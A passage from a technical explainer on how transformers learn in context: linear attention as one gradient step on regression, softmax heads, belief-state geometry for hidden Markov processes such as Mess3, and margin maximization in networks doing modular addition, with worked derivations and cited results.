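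Each input contains n examples and a query x. Example i consists of a list of numbers x_i and an answer y_i, which equals w·x_i plus random noise. The hidden weights w are the same for all the examples in one input, but the experimenter draws new ones for each input, so the network can't store them. It has to infer them from the examples and then predict the answer for x. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

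If w and the noise follow normal distributions, the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression. When each x_i is a single number and w has variance 1, ridge regression estimates w as

Σx_i y_i / (Σx_i² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and multiplies the estimate by x. Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6). Without noise the estimate is 15/5 = 3, which is exactly right. With σ² = 1 it is 15/6 = 2.5, closer to zero because noise might explain part of the pattern. When each x_i contains several numbers, the division becomes the inversion of a matrix.

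### One layer, one step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a very simple attention layer can do part of this calculation. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each example is one token holding x_i and y_i, and the query token holds x and a zero. The query's score for example i is x_i times x. The layer multiplies each score by y_i, adds up the results and multiplies the total by a constant:

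prediction = (η/n) Σy_i x_i x

One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction. Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and the step size η sets how far they move. If a model predicts vx, starts at v = 0, and has loss Σ(vx_i − y_i)²/2n on the examples, its gradient at the start is −Σx_i y_i/n. One step therefore moves v to (η/n)Σx_i y_i, which makes vx equal to the layer's prediction. The layer computes this prediction without storing v.

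For the two examples above, a layer with η = 0.5 predicts 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 for the query x = 1. This is the same as dividing 15 by n/η = 4, whereas ridge regression divides 15 by 5. The ideal divisor depends on the examples, but training fixes the layer's divisor for all inputs.

### Why no other weights do better

With one number per example, a short argument shows that this is the best such a layer can do. Whatever its weights, a single head of linear attention can only output

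(c₁Σx_i² + c₂Σx_i y_i + c₃Σy_i²) x

for some constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. Now flip the signs of w and the noise. Every answer changes sign, including the right answer to the query, and so does Σx_i y_i. The other two sums stay the same. Because an input and its flipped version are equally likely, those two sums push the prediction the wrong way as often as the right way, and all they do is add to the squared error. The best c₁ and c₃ are therefore zero. That leaves a gradient step, and only its size is still open.

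In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved this for any number of inputs per example. They assumed that the inputs and hidden weights w are independent standard normal, that the answers contain noise, and that the network has one head. They first showed that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied estimate of w and the ridge estimate. The layer can't match the ridge estimate exactly, because its output is at most quadratic in the examples and ridge regression needs a matrix inverse. But they then showed that replacing the ridge estimate with a suitable multiple of Σy_i x_i changes the loss only by another constant. The layer can match this new target exactly, so doing so is optimal. The proof uses the same sign flip, plus the fact that rotating all the inputs leaves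 their distribution unchanged, so the step size must be the same in every direction.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves the noise-free version and allows the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer then takes a step of size 1/((n+1)λ/n + T/n) in each direction, where n is the number of examples, λ is the variance in that direction, and T is the sum of the variances over all directions. With ten examples and two directions of variance 1 and 0.25, the step sizes are 0.82 and 2.5. Without the correction for a small number of examples, they would be 1 and 4.

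Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that gradient training reaches the best weights for one layer. All these theorems assume unlimited training tasks.

### The loss after one step and after two

Take the simplest case: y = wx, with w and x standard normal, no noise and n examples. Let S be the average of the n squared inputs. Since y_i = wx_i, the layer predicts ηS·wx, and its error is (1 − ηS)wx. Both w and x have variance 1 and are independent of S, so the loss is

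E[(1 − ηS)²] = 1 − 2ηE[S] + η²E[S²]

The mean of S is 1. S² is the average of the n² products x_i²x_j². The n products with i = j have mean 3, the mean fourth power of a standard normal number, and the other n(n − 1) have mean 1. So E[S²] = (3n + n(n − 1))/n² = (n + 2)/n. The loss is smallest at **η = n/(n + 2)**, where it equals **2/(n + 2)**. Ahn and colleagues' formula gives the same step size when there is one input per example.

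With n = 10, the best step size is 5/6 and the loss is 1/6. An ideal learner could divide y₁ by x₁ to find w and would have zero loss, so the whole 1/6 is approximation error.

A second layer can take a second step. After the first layer, each example token holds the part of its answer that the first step has not yet explained, which is (1 − aS)y_i for a step of size a. A second step of size b leaves an error of (1 − aS)(1 − bS)wx. Writing p = a + b and q = ab, the loss is

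E[(1 − pS + qS²)²] = 1 − 2pE[S] + (p² + 2q)E[S²] − 2pqE[S³] + q²E[S⁴]

For n = 10 the four averages are 1, 1.2, 1.68 and 2.688. Setting the derivatives with respect to p and q to zero gives two equations:

1.2p − 1.68q = 1

1.68p − 2.688q = 1.2

The solution is p = 5/3 and q = 25/42, which gives steps of about 0.52 and 1.15 in either order. The remaining loss is 1 − p + 1.2q = 1/21. The general formula for any n is 8/((n + 2)(n + 4)). One step with 40 examples also leaves a loss of 1/21, so in this task adding the second layer reduces the loss as much as adding 30 examples.

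However, 1/21 is the lowest possible loss only for a restricted class of two-layer networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that two gradient steps are best if the layers can update the answers but not the inputs, and if certain weight matrices are symmetric. Without the first restriction, the first layer can also multiply every x, including the query's, by (1 − γS). The error then becomes (1 − aS)(1 − bS(1 − γS)²)wx. With a = 0.83, b = 1.6875 and γ = 0.25, the loss for ten examples is about 0.022, less than half of 1/21.

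Von Oswald and colleagues saw this advantage in trained networks. Their networks with two or more layers generally beat plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs in this way described them much better. A researcher who took 1/21 as the limit would have found a trained network that beat the supposed optimum, because that optimum was calculated for too small a class of architectures.

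### Predictions with nothing fitted

The derivation lets us predict many properties of the one-layer network before training it. With ten examples whose inputs are single numbers, the network should have a step size of 5/6 and a loss of 1/6. Doubling every answer should double its output, and reordering the examples should change nothing. It should also make predictable errors, because its output is always (5/6)S times the right answer. If all ten inputs are 0.5, then S = 0.25 and the network should give 21% of the right answer. If they are all 2, it should give 3.3 times the right answer. Ridge regression would be exactly right in both cases.

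The errors should get much worse outside the training range. Doubling the scale of all the inputs makes S four times as large on average and raises the loss to 7.7 times the variance of the right answers. A network that always answered zero would have a loss equal to that variance.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on a layer trained with ten examples of ten numbers each and no noise. They compared it with one gradient step, whose size they chose to minimise the loss on 10,000 tasks rather than to match the network, so the comparison has no free parameter. The trained layer had the same loss as the gradient step and made almost the same predictions. After they corrected for a rescaling that doesn't affect the output, the weights matched too, and averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. When they made the inputs or the hidden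 weights larger than in training, the network's loss grew just as the gradient step's did. I find this last result the most convincing, since many methods do well on the training distribution but few fail in the same way outside it.

Their inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, which the proofs for normal inputs don't cover. The calculation for a single step still works, and gives a best step size of 50/33, or about 1.52. With that step size, even the best one-layer network leaves 49% of the variance in the answers unexplained, although ten noise-free examples are enough to recover all ten hidden weights exactly.

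The evidence is weaker for deeper networks because the match depends on tuned parameters. To match a five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a step size and a γ for each layer, ten parameters in all.

### Softmax attention

Real transformers use softmax, so each head outputs a weighted average of the answers, with positive weights. This makes regression harder. Suppose the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the query is −1. The right answer is −1, but every weighted average of 1 and 2 lies between 1 and 2.

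He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found that trained one-layer networks with two or more heads get around this by subtraction. Some heads give high scores to examples that resemble the query, others give high scores to examples that point the opposite way, and the network subtracts one group's average from the other's. The attention scores stay small. For small scores, the softmax weight on example i is about (1/n)(1 + s_i − s̄), where s_i is its score and s̄ is the average score. In the difference between the two heads the constant parts cancel, and what remains is

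(η/n) Σy_i (x_i − x̄) x

This is the gradient step with the average input x̄ subtracted, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. In the example it gives −0.25η, which at least has the right sign. A network with one head can't subtract, so it learns a kernel regressor, which averages the answers of the examples most similar to the query, and its loss is strictly higher. Adding a second head therefore changes the method the best network uses, and the theory for linear attention still describes the result quite well.

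Softmax has an advantage when the number of examples, n, changes. Its weights always add up to 1, so it effectively divides by n. A linear layer trained on ten examples, with no built-in division by n, multiplies the sum Σy_i x_i x by 1/12 however many examples it is given. With 40 examples, it overshoots by a factor of more than three and its loss is 6. If the layer did divide by n, its loss would be 0.0625, close to the best possible 0.048. Similarly, He and colleagues found that softmax networks worked well on longer inputs than those in training, while linear ones performed poorly.

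The optimum depends on the attention function. Ahn and colleagues also analysed attention that sets negative scores to zero, under a mild restriction on the weights. For ten examples of one number each, the best layer again takes one gradient step, of size 4/3, but it uses only the examples with the same sign as the query, about half of them. Its loss is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

In all these results, x_i and y_i are in the same token, unlike in language models. When von Oswald and colleagues made them separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because its first layer had to combine each input with its answer. They could train the network only with softmax in that layer, and training took about ten times as long.

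### Inputs that repeat, drift or change scale

The proofs also assume that the examples are independent of one another, but words in a text are not. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what linear attention does when the inputs are correlated. If the query is independent of the examples, n correlated examples are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

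effective number = n(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and k₂ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example (including itself), averaged over the examples. Independent examples have k₂ = 1.

Letey and colleagues derived the formula for inputs with very many numbers and fairly weak correlations, but it also holds for inputs with one number when there is no noise. Correlation changes E[S²] from 1 + 2/n to 1 + 2k₂/n, so the loss becomes 2/(n/k₂ + 2). If ten examples are really five examples that each appear twice, then k₂ = 2, the effective number of examples is 5, and the loss is 2/7, the same as with five examples. With noise of variance 1, the formula gives an effective number of 6.7, because a repeated input with fresh noise still carries some information.

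The account does worse when the query is also correlated with the examples. All the networks Letey and colleagues tested made smaller errors in this case, but softmax attention improved much more than linear attention, and their theory doesn't explain why. They suggest that softmax can concentrate on the most informative examples, which linear attention can't do because it compresses them all into a few sums. The close match between linear and softmax networks on independent examples therefore doesn't hold for data that look more like real sequences.

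A more basic failure occurs when the scale of x changes from one input to the next. Suppose x has variance 1 in half of all inputs and variance 4 in the other half. With very many examples, S settles at 1 or 4, so the layer would need a step size of 1 for the first kind of input and 1/4 for the second, but it has only one step size. The best compromise is 0.26, which recovers 26% of w in the first kind and 105% in the second, and adding examples doesn't help.

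In *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026) study a task where each example gives two noisy views of one hidden quantity, as a picture and its caption might, and the signal strength differs between inputs. They prove that, for any fixed weights, a single attention layer has zero probability of converging to the Bayes-optimal prediction as the number of examples grows. This holds for linear attention and for softmax attention with any finite number of heads. One linear layer would be enough if the signal strength were the same for every input. When it varies, a specially designed deep network can reach the optimum.

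### Targets that are not straight lines

Mahankali and colleagues proved that even when the answers don't depend linearly on the inputs, the best linear-attention layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model, as long as each target function is as likely to appear as its rotated or sign-flipped versions. Only the step size changes. Neural networks of any depth and width with random weights are their example of such targets. The layer's design keeps it from using the extra structure in these targets.

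This can severely limit the layer. If y = wx², the best step size is zero, because a straight line through the origin is uncorrelated with a parabola centred there. The best layer therefore ignores the examples and always predicts zero, even though a single example would reveal w. If y = wx³, the layer does better, but it leaves 40% of the variance unexplained even with unlimited examples.

The feed-forward parts of a transformer can fix this. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network on sine waves, with one feed-forward block before the attention layer. It behaved almost exactly like a model that transforms the inputs and then takes one gradient step on the transformed version. Attention can do the transforming too. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights by hand so that early attention layers compute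 powers of x (1, x, x², x³, ...) and a final linear layer does the regression. As the number of examples grows, the output approaches ordinary polynomial regression. But this construction only gives an upper bound on the approximation error. It doesn't show that the constrained optimum works this way, whereas the one-step theorems do show how the optimum works for their simpler network.

### Do language models learn this way?

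Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn from examples through similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the evidence doesn't support such a claim. Showing that some weights make a transformer do gradient descent on a given task is very different from showing that a model trained on ordinary text does it. The regression networks were trained only on regression problems, whereas language models are trained to predict the next word and develop the ability to learn from examples along the way.

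Shen and colleagues tested the idea mainly on LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They put up to eight examples in the prompt, separately trained the model on the same examples by gradient descent, and found that the resulting predictions differed clearly. On news items sorted by topic, gradient descent reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512, and it needed 512 examples to do about as well as the model did with a few in its prompt. The order of examples in a batch doesn't affect a gradient step or the sum Σy_i x_i. But shuffling the examples changed the model's predictions, and changed them more than it changed the predictions of training methods that process examples one at a time.

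They also objected that the constructed key and query matrices, which produce the attention scores, would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMa's size, while LLaMa's own matrices have far fewer values near zero. I think this is a weak objection, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and many matrices without zeros have the same products.

The comparison with gradient descent is also weaker than it looks. The theory concerns a small linear model implicit in the attention layers, but Shen and colleagues updated either the whole language model or the value matrices of one layer, and they acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the language model for the implicit model. The result about order is harder to explain away. It rules out the plain sum over examples, at least as a complete account of this language model.

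This is consistent with the one-step theorems, which concern a network with one layer and a particular training distribution. In text, the order of examples carries information, so a network that made the best use of its layers would probably be sensitive to that order. The constrained optimum for text differs from the one for regression, and none of these proofs identifies it.

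## How does attention change Bayesian updating?

In the regression task, the order of the examples carried no information, so summing over them lost nothing. Order matters when the process generating a sequence changes over time, and the ideal way to read such a sequence is one token at a time. Hidden Markov models produce sequences of this kind, and for the simple ones researchers can calculate the ideal prediction at every position.

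### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model moves at random between states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. Most of the work below uses Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step the process switches to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays in the same state. It then emits its state's token with a probability called the clarity, and otherwise emits one of the other two tokens with equal probability. With x = 0.15 and clarity 0.6, it stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits its state's token 60% of the time.

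An ideal observer keeps track of a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. Before the first token, this is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the process spends in each state, which is 1/3 each for Mess3. Each new token changes the belief in two steps. First, the observer accounts for a possible change of hidden state, so a probability p for the A state becomes 0.7p + 0.15(1 − p). Then she applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each state's probability by its chance of emitting the observed token and dividing by the total. If the first token is A, her belief in the A state rises from 1/3 to 0.6. Accounting for a possible change of state lowers it to 0.48, and a second A raises it to 0.735.

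With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal inside a network. The residual stream is the list of numbers passed from layer to layer at each position. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers at each position in the last layer to the three probabilities in the belief. The fitted points formed the fractal, even on sequences they had left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

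This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probability of the next token in Mess3 is a linear function of the belief (for the values above, the chance of an A is 0.26 + 0.22p). A network that predicts well therefore needs something similar to the belief near its output anyway. Shai and colleagues' other process was a better test because many of its 36 beliefs give the same prediction for the next token. The process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the network's representations of the beliefs matched distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found these beliefs only when they combined the activations of all the layers, and they did not test how the network computes them.

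### Adding where Bayes multiplies

Exact updating is recursive, because each new belief depends on the previous one. A single attention layer has no previous belief to update. It adds up contributions from all tokens at once, and the information it takes from one token can't depend on the tokens around it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, proposed that attention computes the following sum instead:

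additive belief = π + Σ [P(state now | token n places back) − π], for n = 0, 1, 2, ...

The first term, π, is the stationary distribution, the best guess before any tokens arrive. Each bracket is the correction for one token, calculated as if the observer had seen only that token. The n = 0 bracket is for the current token. An A adds 0.6 − 1/3 = 0.267 to the probability of the A state and subtracts 0.133 from each of the others. The correction is smaller for older tokens because the process may have changed state in the meantime. Each step multiplies it by 1 − 3x, since the process stays in its state with probability 1 − 2x and arrives from any particular other state with probability x. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so an A seen one step ago adds 0.147 and an A seen two steps ago adds 0.081.

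For a run of identical tokens, the two methods give these beliefs in the favoured state:

| Identical tokens | Exact belief | Additive belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| Very many | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots because it treats every A as if it were the first. After one A, an ideal observer already expects another with probability 0.39 rather than 1/3, so the second A changes her belief less. The two methods can also differ on which state is most likely. After three A's and a B, the B state is more likely under the exact belief (0.44 to 0.41), while the A state is slightly more likely under the additive belief (0.472 to 0.464).

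These differences hardly affect the loss. After four A's, the exact belief gives a 43.8% chance of another A and the additive belief gives 45.2%, which adds about 0.0006 bits to the loss. The two methods are therefore hard to tell apart from the loss alone, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

The main text of the paper writes the equation slightly differently, normalising each row of a transition matrix separately. The paper treats the two forms as equivalent, but they are not, and the main-text form gives 0.715 after four A's. For Mess3, the change only shrinks every correction by the same factor, so the points form the same shape at a smaller scale. A projection of a network's activations has no natural scale, so the absolute size of the overshoot is a poor thing to look for in a network. The relative size of the steps is more useful. In the additive belief, each further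 A adds 0.55 times as much as the one before. In the exact belief, the ratios are 0.51, 0.40 and 0.36.

### What the trained networks do

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each pair of values of x and clarity, using about 15 million tokens per network. The networks had a width of 64, one or two attention heads, and a feed-forward network with 256 units. They ran every possible sequence of up to ten tokens through each network and examined the activations after attention and after the feed-forward network.

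The equation makes definite predictions about the attention head. How much the head attends to a token should depend on how far back it is and not on which token it is, and this weight should fall by a factor of 1 − 3x per position. The value vector, which is what the head reads from a token before weighting it, should point towards the corner of the triangle that belongs to that token. Since softmax makes the weights add up to 1, the head can't use 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on directly. One set of weights that works gives each new token 0.45 of the attention and leaves 0.55 for all the older ones. After four A's, the head would then compute:

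| Token | Attention weight | Value vector's push towards A | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.166 | 0.267 | 0.044 |
| Second | 0.136 | 0.593 | 0.081 |
| Third | 0.248 | 0.593 | 0.147 |
| Fourth | 0.450 | 0.593 | 0.267 |

The contributions add up to 0.538, and adding 1/3 gives 0.872. The first token is an exception because at position 1 it is the only token available and receives all the attention. It therefore keeps a larger weight at later positions, and its value vector must be shorter to compensate.

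The trained network with x = 0.15 and clarity 0.6 looked much like this. Its attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and decayed at close to the predicted rate. The value vectors formed three clusters pointing to the corners of a triangle, and the vector for the first position was shorter than the rest. The activations after attention formed a fractal that closely matched the additive beliefs and differed clearly from the fractal of exact beliefs. The feed-forward network then stretched some regions of this fractal and squeezed others, which brought the activations close to the exact beliefs. So the constrained geometry exists only between attention and the feed-forward network. In the example, the feed-forward network has to turn the point for 0.872 into the point for 0.808. Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

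The match had two flaws. The token embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction, which Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain. The geometry also fitted well only for clarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit worsened gradually outside that range. At high clarity, the additive sum can also give impossible probabilities. With Shai and colleagues' values, x = 0.05 and clarity 0.85, it gives the favoured state a probability of 1.29 after two identical tokens. A network can still represent this point, which lies outside the triangle, but the approximation is very poor there.

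The most convincing prediction is about the number of heads. If x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, so an A one step ago is evidence against the A state now, and an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this alternating pattern. Networks with one head performed worse here and represented the beliefs incompletely. With two heads, the heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions, and their difference alternated as predicted. The softmax regression networks that He and colleagues studied also used a second head for subtraction. Here a property of the training data determines whether the network needs a second head.

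The equation was chosen after looking at the trained networks, although the conference's lay summary of the paper contrasts the theory with observing what transformers do "after the fact". The paper describes inspecting the attention heads first, noticing the clusters and the decay, and then adopting the equation as an ansatz, meaning a guess at the form of the answer. An earlier abstract, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, gives the same order, with the researchers finding the process and then connecting it to the equations. The equation's details are better evidence, because the decay rate comes from the data-generating process and isn't a free parameter, and because the same equation covers networks trained with different values of x. A stronger test would fix the equation first and then train networks on a new process.

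### Is the sum the best that attention can do?

Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive their equation by minimising the loss over an architecture class, so the additive belief is not a constrained optimum in the sense of the one-step regression theorems. It also isn't the best estimate that a weighted sum over tokens can give. For example, two tokens from the process with x = 0.15 and clarity 0.6 can be used to estimate whether the process is now in the A state. Being in that state has a correlation of 0.4 with the current token being an A and 0.22 with the previous token being an A. The equation uses these correlations as weights, with a ratio of 0.55. But the two tokens also have a correlation of 0.088 with each other. Least squares corrects for that overlap and gives weights of 0.384 and 0.186, a ratio of 0.49. For long sequences the best ratio falls to about 0.47 per position.

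If attention had to produce the best possible estimate by itself, its weights should therefore decay faster than they do in the equation, which Piotrowski and colleagues report as a close match to the head. But the later feed-forward network can correct a distorted estimate if the information is still there. Many attention outputs could lead to the same final prediction, so the best loss for the whole layer doesn't determine what attention should compute. The match with 0.55 supports the equation as a description of the head but doesn't show that the head is optimal under its limits.

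The sum also fails on the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them. Any one earlier bit, taken alone, doesn't change the probabilities of the current hidden state, so every correction except the one for the current token is zero. Earlier bits are informative only in combination with other bits. Yet the four-layer network of Shai and colleagues represented the beliefs for this process, so it must have combined tokens in some other way. Piotrowski and colleagues also analyzed networks with more layers, where later layers refine the first layer's result, but their data still came from Mess3, and a sum of separate corrections approximates the beliefs for Mess3 fairly well.

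### Beliefs in larger networks and other data

Later work has mostly tested whether networks represent exact beliefs, rather than how attention builds them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reported that networks trained on several independent processes represent a separate belief about each. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two processes that respond to each other's outputs. If both have three states and the second has three possible outputs, separate beliefs take up less of the network's width, needing only 10 dimensions where a joint belief needs 26. A linear map recovered both beliefs from the trained network with R² of at least 0.992. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one belief inside the network with a different one, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although this didn't work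 for every process they tried.

Large language models can do something similar with processes they see only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models and recovered the beliefs from their activations with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Because beliefs and next-token probabilities are interchangeable in Mess3, they designed new processes in which next-token probabilities don't determine beliefs. For two of the three new families, the activations contained information about beliefs that next-token probabilities could not supply; for the third, the result varied. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of the best predictor that sees just the last four or so tokens. Balcells and colleagues caution that the models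 may represent some other quantity from which a linear map can recover beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary language, produced by steering a model's writing with a hidden Markov chain. Transformers trained on this text learned the expected belief geometry, though it was not the dominant structure in their activations.

How close a network gets to the exact belief depends on its size and the length of the input. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared the uncertainty in a 2.68-million-parameter transformer's predictions with the uncertainty under exact updating. The average difference was 0.000075 bits on sequences of up to 20 tokens, the length used in training, but 0.0125 bits at 30 tokens and 0.029 at 50. The exact solution on the training distribution doesn't predict these errors, and *Small transformers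 track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that analyzing the ideal learner alone doesn't predict what happens on sequences left out of training.

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained a four-layer network on Mess3 for 100 million steps, a hundred times longer than Shai and colleagues had. The error in its representation of the exact beliefs fell for roughly the first 30 million steps, then rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was moving toward the closest approximation to the exact beliefs that it could represent, and passed near the exact beliefs on the way. This was a single run, and his simple model of the effect did not fit the measured curve. If he is right, the network's final state reflects its limits, but nobody has calculated what that state should be.

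## Can an algorithm be derived from the best solution alone?

Piotrowski and colleagues found their equation by inspecting trained networks. For another family of small networks, researchers derived the internal algorithm from an optimisation problem. The task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Researchers usually choose a prime p, such as 113. The network receives two numbers between 0 and p − 1, gives each of the p possible answers a score called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

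Limits on width and depth hardly narrow down the solutions to this task. A network with one hidden layer can store the entire addition table, with two neurons for every pair of inputs, or it can compute the sums with waves. Both solutions are right on every input, so accuracy can't explain why training produces one and not the other. They differ in how large the weights must be to give a confident answer, and weight size is a soft constraint.

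### How training widens the margin

The margin on one input is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin on any of its inputs. In a homogeneous network of order L, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every output, and therefore the margin, by c^L. Researchers therefore compare networks by their normalised margin, which is the margin after scaling the weights to a total size of 1.

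Suppose two networks of order 3 get every answer right, with normalised margins of 0.001 and 0.002. To reach a margin of 10, the first needs weights of size 21.5, while the second needs only 17.1. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. That penalty is 464 for the first network and 292 for the second, so the second has the lower loss plus penalty. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise loss plus penalty approach the highest possible normalised margin.

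Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied training without any penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, larger weights always lower the loss, so the weights keep growing. The loss on an example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and gradient descent mostly increases those margins. Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls once the network gets every training example right.

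Their theorem requires a homogeneous network, which rules out bias terms (constants added inside a layer). The loss must have an exponential tail, as the usual classification losses do, and must at some point fall low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the theorem covers only idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

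Even then, the theorem shows only that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point, where, roughly speaking, no small change of direction raises the margin to first order. Every such point gives the maximum margin in a linear model, but may not in deeper networks, and Lyu and Li note that examples where gradient descent ends up with a smaller margin are easy to construct. Progress is also slow, because the weights grow only as a power of the logarithm of training time. When Lyu and Li trained networks on images of handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant step size and about 0.0012 with steps that grew as the loss fell. Whether a given network has come close to the maximum margin therefore has to be checked by measurement.

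### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the algorithm by inspecting the weights of a trained network, with no theory of what the best weights would be. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers for p = 113. The network places each number a on a circle, at an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles with identities such as

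cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest for the right answer because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much higher, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

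The network needs several frequencies because a single cosine barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With p = 7 there are only three different frequencies, and the cosines can be written out in full:

| Distance of the candidate from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
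| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer is 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, 1.60 with frequencies 1 and 2, and 3.5 with all three. The waves all peak at the right answer and cancel everywhere else. For any prime p above 2, adding all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives the right answer a score of (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer −1/2, so the gap is p/2.

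### Deriving the weights

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training should produce waves at all. They analysed a simpler network with one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron adds a weight u_a for the first number to a weight v_b for the second, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by an output weight:

contribution to the logit of c = (u_a + v_b)² w_c

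The goal is to find the weights with the highest margin on all p² pairs, among all networks of the same size. Morwani and colleagues measured size with the L₂,₃ norm, which is calculated by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes, and taking the cube root. This network has order 3, so doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its contribution to the logits by eight, and its contribution to the sum of cubes grows by the same factor. Replacing one neuron with several smaller copies can therefore leave both the logits and the norm unchanged.

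The true margin is hard to optimise because it depends on the worst input and the highest-scoring wrong answer, and those depend on all the neurons together. So Morwani and colleagues replaced it with an averaged margin, the gap between the right answer and the average wrong answer, averaged over all inputs. The averaged margin is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so they could look for the best single neuron. The averaged margin is also never smaller than the true margin. If a network made only of best neurons has the same gap on every input and for every wrong answer, its true margin equals the largest possible averaged margin, so no network can have a larger true margin.

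To find the best neuron, write each of the lists u, v and w as a sum of waves, which is always possible. The squared terms u_a² and v_b² raise the right answer no more than they raise the average wrong one, so they drop out. Of the cross term 2u_a v_b, only waves that have the same frequency in all three lists survive the averaging. The neuron's averaged margin is

4/((p − 1)p²) × Σ U_k V_k W_k cos(α_k + β_k − γ_k)

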